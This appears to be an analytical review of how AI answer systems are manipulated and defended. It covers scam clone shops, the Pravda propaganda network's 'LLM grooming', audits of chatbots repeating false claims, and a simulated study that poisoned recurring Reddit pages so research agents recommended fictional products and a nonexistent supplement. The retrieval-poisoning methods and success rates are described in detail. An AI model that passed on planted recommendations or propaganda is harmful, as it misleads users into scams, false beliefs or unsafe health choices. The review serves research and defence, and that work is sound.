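The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. The researchers wrote matching articles about five little-known travel destinations, putting one of each pair on a site that AI systems often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers first. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear at all, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog had no effect within a week.

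The new blog failed, whereas Germain's personal website worked within a day in the hot-dog test. But Germain's site already existed, and he was a known journalist writing about journalists. The topics and systems also differed, so these two tests can't show which difference mattered. The blog's failure fits the expectation that a new website starts at a disadvantage.

### Imitation shops

Some sellers imitate real brands instead of promoting their own. In June 2026, *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had linked to fake versions of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The fake shops offered discounts of up to 80% and stole customers' payment details. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*, the scammers exploited Russell & Bromley's disappearance as an independent retailer.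 People were presumably still looking for the shop, whose own website no longer competed with the copies.

The reports came from Ask Silver, which suspected that someone had deliberately "poisoned" ChatGPT with fake pages. As a scam-checking service, Ask Silver is an interested party. Scammers also build fake shops to catch people using ordinary search engines, so an AI answer system could pick one up even if nobody aimed it at AI.

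In November, a commercial firm called Podqi ran a broader test of how often shoppers might see such sites (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). It asked three chatbots about roughly 151 brands, with questions such as where to buy them and whether they had regional websites. It counted a site as risky if the site impersonated a real retailer, used the name of a defunct one or sold knockoffs. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%.

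Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and only 9% warned the shopper away. Smaller brands were the most likely to lose out to risky sites, which fits the pattern of data voids, since there are usually fewer pages about them. Questions about regional websites also caused more problems than other questions. If a brand has no site for a particular country, an impostor can be the closest match.

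Podqi's figures measure exposure to bad shops, not deliberate manipulation of AI. They also can't show whether the shops' owners had switched from another tactic, such as self-promoting lists.

### YouTube removes channels in groups

Manipulators who turn to YouTube will face filters there too. YouTube's *Spam Policy* prohibits mass-produced videos, repetitive comments and technical tricks for avoiding detection, and it applies to coordinated networks of channels as well as to single channels.

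Google researchers have described a system for removing such networks. According to Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*, the system first groups accounts that probably share software or a script, then removes the whole group if enough of them are publishing from the same AI-generated template. Over six months it removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups, or fewer than three channels per group on average. Google has not confirmed that YouTube uses this system. The system targeted AI-generated spam in general, so the figures do not measure how many of the channels were meant to influence AI answers.

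Removing whole groups resembles what Wang and colleagues recommended against counterfeit shops, but it can also affect honest people who work in similar ways. The researchers reported that fewer than 1% of removals were overturned, but that could still mean hundreds of groups, and the figure doesn't count any wrongly removed owners who never appealed or who appealed and lost. The Next Web's *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* argued that YouTube's signals can't reliably distinguish mass-produced channels from channels whose creators never show their faces.

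YouTube's filter also can't compare a video with posts on other sites. The provider that Liu and colleagues paid spread its 13 posts over five sites, with no more than five on any one site. An AI answer system that reads all five is better placed to detect similar posts appearing within half an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for this pattern and for accounts that abruptly change subject, but did not test how well this would work or how many honest posts it would wrongly flag.

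AI answers may keep citing a post after a platform removes it. On the eleventh day of their three-topic test, Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the invented concept on each of the four remaining days. A short campaign could therefore outlast the removal of its posts, at least for a few days.

### Paid reviewers, comments and cloaked pages

A filter that detects templates gives manipulators a reason to pay real people. If a company hires 10 YouTube reviewers, each with their own script and style, the videos will not share a template. This costs more than generating 10 videos with AI, so the filter may reduce manipulation by making it more expensive. Nobody seems to have measured whether companies are doing this. Google added a guideline in July against fake reviews and reviews with undisclosed incentives, but it applies to review excerpts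 shown in search results.

Forum comments are another likely destination because AI answer systems often cite forums. Reddit was the most-cited site for both Google's AI search and Grok in Liu and colleagues' March test. It was also one of the harder sites to post on, because it restricts accounts with little approval from other users and its communities are strict about deleting posts. Providers with old accounts could again have an advantage over newcomers. Zhang and colleagues have shown in simulations that text planted on publicly editable sites can influence research agents, but simulations can't show how often companies plant it.

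Manipulators could also use cloaking to show promotional claims only to an AI company's crawler. Google's policy bans pages that insert text only when a search engine requests them. But a page could show Google's crawler the same text as human visitors and show the altered version only to another company's crawler. Google would then see nothing wrong, so the other company would have to check for cloaking itself. This is a prediction based on how cloaking works, since there seem to be no public measurements of how many sellers do it.

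### Before and after the policy change

No published study appears to have measured manipulation of AI answers both before and after Google's change on 15 May. Liu and colleagues ran their tests in March and April, and Podqi's results came out in November, but they asked different questions and counted different things. Without a comparable figure from the spring, Gemini's low rate of risky shops can't be credited to the new policy. Evidence that sellers use YouTube, forums or imitation shops also does not show that the policy drove them there, since they may already have been using those channels.

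A simple comparison of the months before and after the 15 May policy change would also be hard to interpret. Google began a broad update of its ranking systems six days later, on 21 May, and took almost 12 days to complete it. The June and August spam updates followed. A fall in manipulation over the summer could have come from any of these. If Google was already enforcing the rule, as it says, there may have been no change in enforcement on 15 May to measure.

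## How have propaganda networks responded to blocking?

Governments have banned or sanctioned several pro-Russian websites on known dates, so propagandists' reactions should be easier to trace than sellers' reactions to Google's policy change. The most studied case is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It is separate from the Russian news site Pravda.ru.

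### How the network works

The network copies material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators onto sites that look independent of each other, and produces no stories of its own, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims, counted about 150 sites in March 2025. Around 40 were Russian-language sites named after places in Ukraine, 70 were aimed at European countries, and 30 at countries elsewhere. The rest covered subjects such as NATO or Donald Trump. The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

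Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reported that a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR had analysed the German edition. The site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years. About 80% of its sources were channels on the messaging app Telegram, some belonging to state media such as RT (formerly Russia Today) and others to anonymous accounts. The EU has banned RT since 2022, but the German site carries RT's stories at an address that a block on RT's own sites does not cover.

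Researchers suspect that the network is meant for machines because it publishes so much for so few readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated its output at 3.6 million articles a year. Yet NewsGuard found that one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and its Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The project's researchers called the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", or flooding the web with text so that language models will repeat it, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

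The evidence of intent is circumstantial. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide, but NewsGuard does not identify him as the network's operator. The network may also publish so much for so few readers because automated copying takes little effort and Russian propagandists often exaggerate their reach to justify their budgets.

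### Why the audits disagree

In an audit that drew wide attention to the network, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%.

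Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure in April 2025 (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They asked four chatbots each of 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three were about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, confirmed a false claim.

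Other researchers have counted different things. In *Talking points*, a test of chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) counted every answer that cited a Russian state-attributed source, whether or not the answer supported the source's claims. The British think tank Demos tested 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Euronews (2026) described as a fake human rights group. Miller, who co-wrote the Demos study, summarises its results in *AI Manipulation*.

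NewsGuard also worked on a newer test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The Global Disinformation Index, an organisation that tracks disinformation sites, deliberately chose claims with little or no mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

| Test | Questions | Systems | What counted | Result |
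|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, each asked three ways | 10 chatbots, 450 answers | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, mostly on very specific claims | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions about the war, in five languages | 4 chatbots, 300 answers | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
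| Miller (Demos), July 2026 | 50 narratives from one Russian group | 5 models, 3,000 answers | Supporting or amplifying the claim | 17% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 claims, each asked two ways | 6 chatbots, 180 answers | Failing to debunk the claim fully | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims in data voids | 2 models, 256 answers | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 70% and 71% |

The rule for counting answers can change a result more than threefold. In GDI's test, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of answers and Mistral Large in 71%, but many of these answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers. Counting only answers that support a narrative can also miss many that use it without naming its source. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reported that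 17% of the answers in the Demos test supported the Russian narratives and another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from.

The wording of questions matters too. Maristany de las Casas found Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of those to biased questions, and 24% of those to requests for material supporting a fixed view. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, but six of the chatbots repeated the claim that he had. When Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots whether Zelensky had banned it, none of the 32 answers cited Pravda, according to an appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025).

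NewsGuard's own publicity may also have helped, because by the time Alyukov and colleagues asked about the claim, chatbots could find articles debunking it. In an informal retest, the Australian university UTS (2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected this claim and another from NewsGuard's audit and linked to fact-checkers. Chatbots can therefore do better on a published test question without any filtering.

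Some of the variation in answers is due to chance. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Some answers stated that it had, some attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, with or without a warning, and others reported finding no evidence for it.

None of these tests measures how often ordinary users see propaganda, because the researchers chose questions about propaganda claims or the war. Google raised this objection with NPR, calling the test questions rare. NPR also found that complete failures were less common with chatbots than with ordinary search engines, but more common with the AI summaries above search results. It counted a search as a complete failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim.

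### Deliberate seeding or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that Pravda appeared in answers mainly because of data voids. All 34 answers that cited the network responded to questions from NewsGuard or questions matching obscure Pravda stories. None of the answers about the three widely debunked claims cited it. The researchers argued that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They also pointed out that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while someone trying to exploit data voids would probably concentrate on obscure subjects.

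The opposing explanation, set out in Lawfare, is that propagandists exploit data voids on purpose. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that republishes everything in dozens of languages will fill many voids without looking for them. Under either explanation, chatbots would cite its pages mostly on obscure questions, where competition is weakest. The citation pattern is therefore weak evidence of the operator's intent, but it does suggest that the network has little influence on well-covered subjects.

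Demos's work drew a similar objection. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepted that chatbots sometimes answer leading questions about invented stories as if the stories were true, but argued that this does not prove Russia placed the stories to influence AI.

NewsGuard's headline figure of 34% has another weakness as a measure of the network's influence. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article containing one, so at least 95 of the 151 had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cited sources, which could account for many of these, but other sites also carried the claims. Alyukov and colleagues found 21 answers that supported a false claim, and only four of them used Pravda links to do so.

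If most false answers reach users without a visible link to Pravda, blocking Pravda may not prevent many of them. Alyukov and colleagues recommend filling data voids with reliable reporting. NewsGuard offers a filter that removes a false article and gives the model a debunk instead. NewsGuard reported good results, but it sells the data the filter uses, and the filter only works on claims that someone has already checked.

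### Sanctions and replacement sites

The timing of the Pravda network's expansion in 2022 fits a response to blocking. The EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March, and NewsGuard dates the launch of the Pravda sites to April. Copying the banned outlets' stories to new addresses would be an obvious way around the ban. But Russia had invaded Ukraine in February, which gave propagandists a reason to expand even without a ban. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) traced the network back to news aggregators that had spread pro-Kremlin content since 2014.

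The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, announced in July 2025 that the EU had sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. Moldova followed in August. A year later, LB.ua's *ЦПД* (2026) reported on an investigation by a Ukrainian government centre and the private intelligence company Molfar. The investigation found that the network was still running and had expanded to more places and languages, with over 150 sites in more than 80 languages. Exposure and sanctions therefore did not stop the network, but the findings don't show that they caused its expansion, since it was already growing.

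NewsGuard predicted in 2025 that new sites would replace any Pravda sites that were blocked, because the network keeps adding addresses. No public record seems to show which addresses disappeared after a block and which ones replaced them. At least one of the main addresses, news-pravda.com, stayed in use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, was still collecting pages from it in November 2025, four months after the EU sanctions. Sanctioning TigerWeb did not take its sites offline, whereas the sellers of counterfeit handbags changed addresses because brands had seized the old ones.

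Blocking may also be easier than the whack-a-mole comparison suggests. Many of the network's editions, including those about NATO, Trump and Denmark, share the address news-pravda.com and differ only in the word before it, so a single rule can block them all. A filter has to list the network's older sites individually because they have separate addresses.

Not every part of the network has kept growing. The German edition published 800,000 articles over three years, an average of more than 700 a day, but in June 2026 it averaged about 100 a day. Sanctions could have contributed to this fall, but so could a change of software or priorities, and output figures for one edition aren't enough to tell which.

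### Copies on sites that are not blocked

Propagandists don't need a replacement site if other sites republish their material, because a filter that blocks only the original publisher would miss the copies. In the ISD test, ChatGPT cited an RT article reposted by an Azerbaijani site, alongside reputable sources, when asked in Italian, Spanish and German for lists of Ukrainian war crimes. DeepSeek linked to VT Foreign Policy, a site known to spread material from Russian operations, including the EU-sanctioned Foundation to Battle Injustice.

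Wikipedia could also carry Pravda's claims into AI answer systems that block the Pravda sites themselves, because some of its articles cite those sites. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found 1,907 links to 162 Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, in 44 languages. About half were on the Russian edition and 30% on the Ukrainian one, with 133 links in English. The researchers did not trace any of these links into an AI answer, and editors may have added many in good faith. The links became more frequent after the 2022 invasion, when people were also writing much more about the war.

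False attribution can also get past a source-level filter. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, the chatbot attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites and state media had circulated a video imitating the magazine.

*SWARM* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much a blocklist of known propaganda sites misses. It contains 2,183 search results in nine languages, and trained coders marked whether each page supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the supporting pages because many were on mainstream sites. Judging pages by their text worked better, but the best language model scored only 0.73 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed propaganda and false alarms. Smaller models often mistook a page about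 a narrative for one that supported it, which could lead a filter to remove articles that debunk the narrative.

To test how an effective blocklist changes answers, GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and only one with it. Yet 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, which is not a meaningful difference. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but removing almost all the listed sites from the search results did not remove most of the false answers.

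Longer lists also introduce errors. Dutch internet providers combined several countries' lists of sanctioned Russian sites into one with more than 700 targets. Van der Sar found in *EU Ban on Russian War Propaganda Misfires* that the combined list included the Chinese social network Weibo and pirate television services. An AI company that copied such a list would block unrelated sites too.

### What AI companies have disclosed

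AI companies have said little about whether they exclude Pravda. After the Demos study, OpenAI said that it filters harmful content and works on detecting covert influence campaigns, and Mistral said that it keeps improving its methods. Microsoft told NPR that its answers rely on search results. Its AI summaries then stopped appearing for the questions they had gotten wrong, which prevents those errors but doesn't protect against new false claims. Meta said that it filters its models' training data.

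Training data is the only place where a developer has documented such a block. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, reports excluding domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Such exclusions could matter because many developers train on Common Crawl. DFRLab found that this web archive held 37 pages from the English Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those pages are still a tiny share of the archive, and a model doesn't necessarily learn the text in it. DFRLab also found nearly 10,000 archived pages from another Russian operation but could not get a large Meta model to reproduce any of them.

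Some systems had no effective block on sanctioned outlets in 2026. Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. Three wrote full summaries with links and quotes, sometimes after reading pages that mentioned the sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The testers asked for these outlets by name, so the result doesn't show that the chatbots would have used them otherwise.

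Later tests found fewer citations of Pravda. Its sites appeared in 12% of answers in NewsGuard's March 2025 test and 8% in Alyukov and colleagues' April test. In October, the ISD test found only two Pravda links in 300 answers, and in NDR's more recent test, answers to two of 30 questions cited the network. But the ISD test used broad questions about the war, which were less likely to lead to obscure Pravda stories, so the fall may reflect the choice of questions as much as any filter.

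Web traffic suggests that at least one chatbot was still linking to the network. 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reported that, between October and December 2025, Claude supplied nearly 10% of the visits that reached News-Pravda through links on other sites. Visible links can understate a site's influence. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing sources, so its researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used.

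## Can AI answer systems stop reading pages that anyone can edit?

A blocklist of known propaganda sites misses the same claims when they appear elsewhere, including on sites where anyone can post. An AI company could also block every site that carries user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested this filter and several others on research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations.

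### Why the same pages keep coming back

Zhang and colleagues tested whether running many searches protects an agent from any single bad page. They gave 176 questions to three openly available research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding brunch in Detroit. Most questions within a topic were rewordings of each other. The researchers favoured subjects on which people value advice from other users and manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

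Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from eight sites: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. Reddit supplied more than half of these. The researchers then calculated how often each editable page u came up within a topic:

recurrence of u = questions for which the agent retrieved u / all questions in the topic

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had an editable page that came up for two or more questions.

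This is probably because the agents' searches differ in wording but not much in meaning, and they all go to the same search engine. If the web has only a few popular discussions about cancelling Comcast, six searches on the subject will mostly return those discussions. A manipulator who alters one of these discussions therefore doesn't need to know how a user will phrase the question. The same page can also reach more than one agent. Co-STORM and STORM together found 181 recurring editable pages, and 37 of these came up in both.

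Some topics had very little overlap. On weight-loss supplements, no agent found more than one recurring editable page, probably because health authorities and other established sites filled the results.

### One altered page

Zhang and colleagues simulated the attack without posting anything on the web. Their software let each agent search normally and changed the results only if they included a chosen page. It then added a short recommendation for a made-up product to that page's text before the agent received it.

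In the main test, the agents saw only a search engine's excerpt from each result, because Reddit blocks simple programs from fetching its pages. The excerpts were about 25 words long, and the researchers added about 13 words to one page per topic.

| Agent | Runs that received the altered page | Reports naming the product, all runs | Reports naming the product, exposed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
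| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

The middle column measures the attack as a whole, while the last column measures only persuasion. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as a share of the generated reports, but that range covers only the runs in which the agent received the altered page. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the product. Altering three pages per topic raised that share to 33–46%, largely because the agents were more likely to receive at least one altered page.

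Adding 13 words to a 25-word excerpt makes the planted text a large share of the result. The researchers therefore repeated the test with full Reddit threads, using three altered pages per topic and a longer planted passage that made up 0.5–4% of everything the agent retrieved. The long honest discussion around the planted text weakened the attack, but the product still appeared in 30–53% of reports from exposed runs and 18–31% of all reports.

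The subject also mattered. STORM passed on every recommendation it received for a fictional roadside assistance company, but none for a fictional cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that language models are more likely to discount recommendations for unknown cryptocurrencies. Each of these results comes from only a few runs.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old when the study came out, and current models may respond differently. The researchers also assumed that the planted text would stay online until the search engine collected it, and did not test how often moderators would delete it first. On the other hand, they always put the text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off, and a real comment could appear higher.

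### A supplement that does not exist

Zhang and colleagues' second test covered medical supplements, where a bad recommendation could injure someone. They adapted 460 questions from posts in Reddit communities about supplements, peptides and "biohacking", choosing substances with little or no reliable evidence that they work. The simulated manipulator's goal was to get Co-STORM to recommend a compound that does not exist.

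Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 reports (10%). When it received the text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 51% in the main test. The attack did worse overall because searches returned the altered text less often. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the greater variety of questions, which makes any one page less likely to keep coming up.

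The 10% figure may still be too high for supplement questions in general. The questions were originally Reddit posts, so searches based on them were probably more likely than usual to return Reddit pages.

### What blocking eight sites costs

Zhang and colleagues then blocked all eight sites and ran Co-STORM on the original 176 questions to see how much the reports would suffer. Blocking the sites necessarily stops the attack, since every altered page was on one of them.

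A language model trained to grade text scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The sources also became more alike: source diversity, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the sources' vectors, fell from 0.604 to 0.585. Co-STORM retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports were 6% shorter.

These changes are small, yet Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking degrades the reports. They argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, and that the diversity measure doesn't fully capture the difference between a first-hand account and an official page. Both objections are reasonable. But scores that can't detect a loss of quality aren't evidence of one, so the conclusion rests on an argument about what people post on these sites. That argument is plausible for some topics,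 such as how hard it is to cancel Comcast, where former customers are probably more informative than the company.

An average over 11 topics could also hide a large loss in a few of them. Co-STORM found 20 recurring editable pages about cancelling Comcast and none about weight-loss supplements, so blocking should matter far more for the first topic. A better test would score each topic separately and ask people whether the reports had lost anything they needed. Co-STORM didn't replace the blocked pages, so the test should also let the agent search for others, which might recover part of the loss.

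The test also leaves out displacement, because the simulated manipulator stayed on the blocked sites. A real one could move to many others. Yelp, Xfinity's customer forum and LinkedIn all carry users' posts, and none is among the eight blocked sites. Some of the study's sample reports cite Yelp and the Xfinity forum, even though the agents wrote those reports without any attack. According to Axios' *LinkedIn is becoming a top source for AI chatbots* (2026), the marketing platform Profound found that chatbots were citing LinkedIn twice as often in March as in November.

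### Keeping the sites and filtering the text

A company that wants to keep honest Reddit comments could try to remove only the poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of a perplexity filter on 300 excerpts with planted text and 300 honest ones of similar length. They measured AUROC, the probability that a filter ranks a random poisoned excerpt as more suspicious than a random honest one. The best version scored 0.675, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

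Worse, the poisoned excerpts were more fluent than the honest comments. A perplexity filter normally removes the least fluent text, so it would remove honest comments first. Removing the most fluent text instead would still get about a third of the pairs wrong, and it would penalise people for writing clearly.

A language model could also read each passage and judge whether it looks like manipulation. The researchers calculated how many extra model calls this would require but did not test its accuracy. Screening only pages from the eight sites would increase an agent's model calls by 7–11%, and screening every page would increase them by 33–61%. Screening only the eight sites seems practical if it works. A small specialised classifier would need less computation per passage, but it would have to be trained on labelled examples of poisoned and honest comments, and Zhang and colleagues know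 of no such collection. Both a classifier and a language model could mistake an honest recommendation for an advertisement.

The last filter examined compares finished reports. In successful attacks, the average similarity between the poisoned report and a clean report on the same question was 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent. Clean reports on different questions within a topic were less alike, at 0.72 to 0.80, so the planted recommendation did not make a report stand out.

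Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been a stricter test, since reports on different questions should differ anyway. A similarity score for a whole report is also poorly suited to finding one added sentence. Checking for brand names that appear only in the poisoned version might work better, but it would still require a clean report for comparison, which a real AI answer system doesn't have.

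### Leaving it to moderators

AI companies that don't filter user-generated content themselves depend on the people who moderate it, as Triedman, one of the Cornell researchers, pointed out in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. His co-author Zhang added that moderators can't easily recognise planted text because ordinary users also recommend restaurants and products.

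Some moderators have responded with much broader rules. In June 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, they said companies were using the community to influence AI search. Zhang and colleagues say such changes followed the release of their draft. But the moderators cited spam they had seen themselves and a surge of interest in peptides, so the draft may have had nothing to do with the ban.

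A ban on a whole subject also stops people with honest questions, but doing better with narrower rules is hard. The r/biohackers moderators described a thread in which an apparently ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app. After other people had replied, the user edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderators believe the app's makers were behind the thread. A filter that checked posts only when they first appeared would have missed the link.

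Reddit told 404 Media that it has spent 20 years detecting fake accounts and will ask suspicious automated ones to prove that a human runs them. That would hinder bots more than people paid by a company to post. False material can last a long time on Wikipedia, even though volunteers can correct each other's edits. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor of the Chinese edition who wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that nobody exposed for more than a decade.

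### What commercial systems already leave out

At least one company's products seem to avoid sites that anyone can edit. When Zhang and colleagues put the same 176 questions to OpenAI's Deep Research, only three of its 748 citations, or 0.4%, were to the eight sites. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, 623 of 5,157 citations were to those sites, or 12.1%, and 19 of its citations were to one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity. The researchers did not attack either product, because that would have meant publishing false claims on the real web. They could see only what each product cited, not everything it read.

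Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, found a similar gap on political questions. They classified sources by "content-injection barrier", meaning how hard it is to publish something there. Social platforms and self-run websites have a low barrier, news organisations and companies a medium one, and universities and governments a high one. A party's own website forms a separate category. In May 2026, they collected 3,861 answers about the policies of US and Japanese parties:

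| Model with web search | Low-barrier citations, US | Low-barrier citations, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.9% | 17.2% |

Political parties' own websites supplied 67% of GPT-5's citations for the US and 83% for Japan. Outsiders can't easily plant text on those sites, but a party's account of its own policies is hardly neutral. Avoiding manipulation by outsiders can therefore make an answer system more dependent on sources with a stake in the answer. Relying on a company's product pages would raise the same problem.

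Citation counts can also overstate the danger. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025), an earlier study from the same company, QueryLift, found that answer systems often cited low-barrier sources but that the answers tended to reflect those sources' content poorly.

In August 2026, ChatGPT appeared to suddenly reduce its use of Reddit. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported that Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from 3.83% in late July and early August to 0.52% from 14 to 17 August. The figures came from Promptwatch, a company that tracks AI citations. *Reddit lost 86% of its ChatGPT citations* (2026), a post on a marketing company's blog, reported that Reddit's share in Google's AI Overviews fell much less over roughly the same weeks, from 2.37% to 2.10%.

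Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether this was a deliberate filter. Promptwatch's data showed that about a week before the drop, ChatGPT began aiming many more of its searches at particular sites, which could have left Reddit out without any rule against it. The programmer Simon Willison looked for an instruction to avoid Reddit and found none, but he notes that OpenAI hides its instructions (Willison, 2026). Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its own data. Lawfare reported that after a similar fall in September 2025, some analysts blamed a technical change at Google, while others thought OpenAI had deliberately rebalanced ChatGPT's sources.

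Five days after the drop, the blog post recommended that companies put more work into their own help pages, YouTube videos and public Facebook posts. Axios quoted an executive at the public relations firm Burson who told brands to use many channels because the number of citations each one gets rises and falls. This advice applies to honest companies as much as to manipulators, and it doesn't show that anyone followed it, but it suggests that manipulators could move to other sites with little planning.

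### Allowlists and reputation scores

A blocklist admits every site that nobody has thought to exclude, while an allowlist admits only named sites, so a manipulator gains nothing by setting up a new one. Developers who use OpenAI's search tool can list up to 100 sites to allow or up to 100 to block, according to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation. In its example, a question about a diabetes drug, the allowed sites are two US government databases of medical research, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies. The blocked sites are Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

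An allowlist suits medicine because a few institutions publish much of what a careful answer needs. No such list exists for brunch in Detroit, where the most useful sources may be local blogs and customer reviews. According to OpenAI's help pages, people who use ChatGPT's deep research can restrict it to chosen sites, or tell it to prioritise those sites while still searching the rest of the web. The second option is more flexible, but a manipulator can still use the other sites to influence the answer.

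A list also protects an answer only if the software enforces it. A developer reported in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that blocked sites got through in 13 of 213 cases (6%). This is one person's unexplained result, and the cause may have been an error in how the sites' names were written.

Reputation scores avoid the need to list every site. Google's PageRank was an early version, based on links. Mochizuki and colleagues describe a newer system, AuthGR, in which a model judges a page's authority from its text and from screenshots showing the layout and the amount of advertising. They argue that manipulators can imitate all of these features. Propagandists in the Russian operation Doppelganger built more than 700 fake news sites, copying the designs of real ones. A score based on the publisher's identity would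 be harder to fool with copied designs, but it would not help if a manipulator got a page onto the real publisher's site.

### False phone numbers on official websites

Scammers have put false phone numbers on university and government websites. In July 2025, the security company ZeroFox searched for a travel company's contact details, and one of the first results was a PDF with a false phone number on the University of Michigan's file-sharing service. ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* reports that dozens of similar files about other companies had appeared there within 24 hours. The scammers had also used the sites of several other universities and Pennsylvania's gambling regulator, and had copied the numbers onto public pages on sites such as Goodreads. The scammers who answer these numbers may ask callers for personal details or money.

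ZeroFox believes that the scammers chose these sites for their reputation. It also believes that language models such as Gemini treat .edu and .gov addresses as trustworthy, but it gives no measurements to support this. The files might have reached AI answers only because they ranked well in ordinary search.

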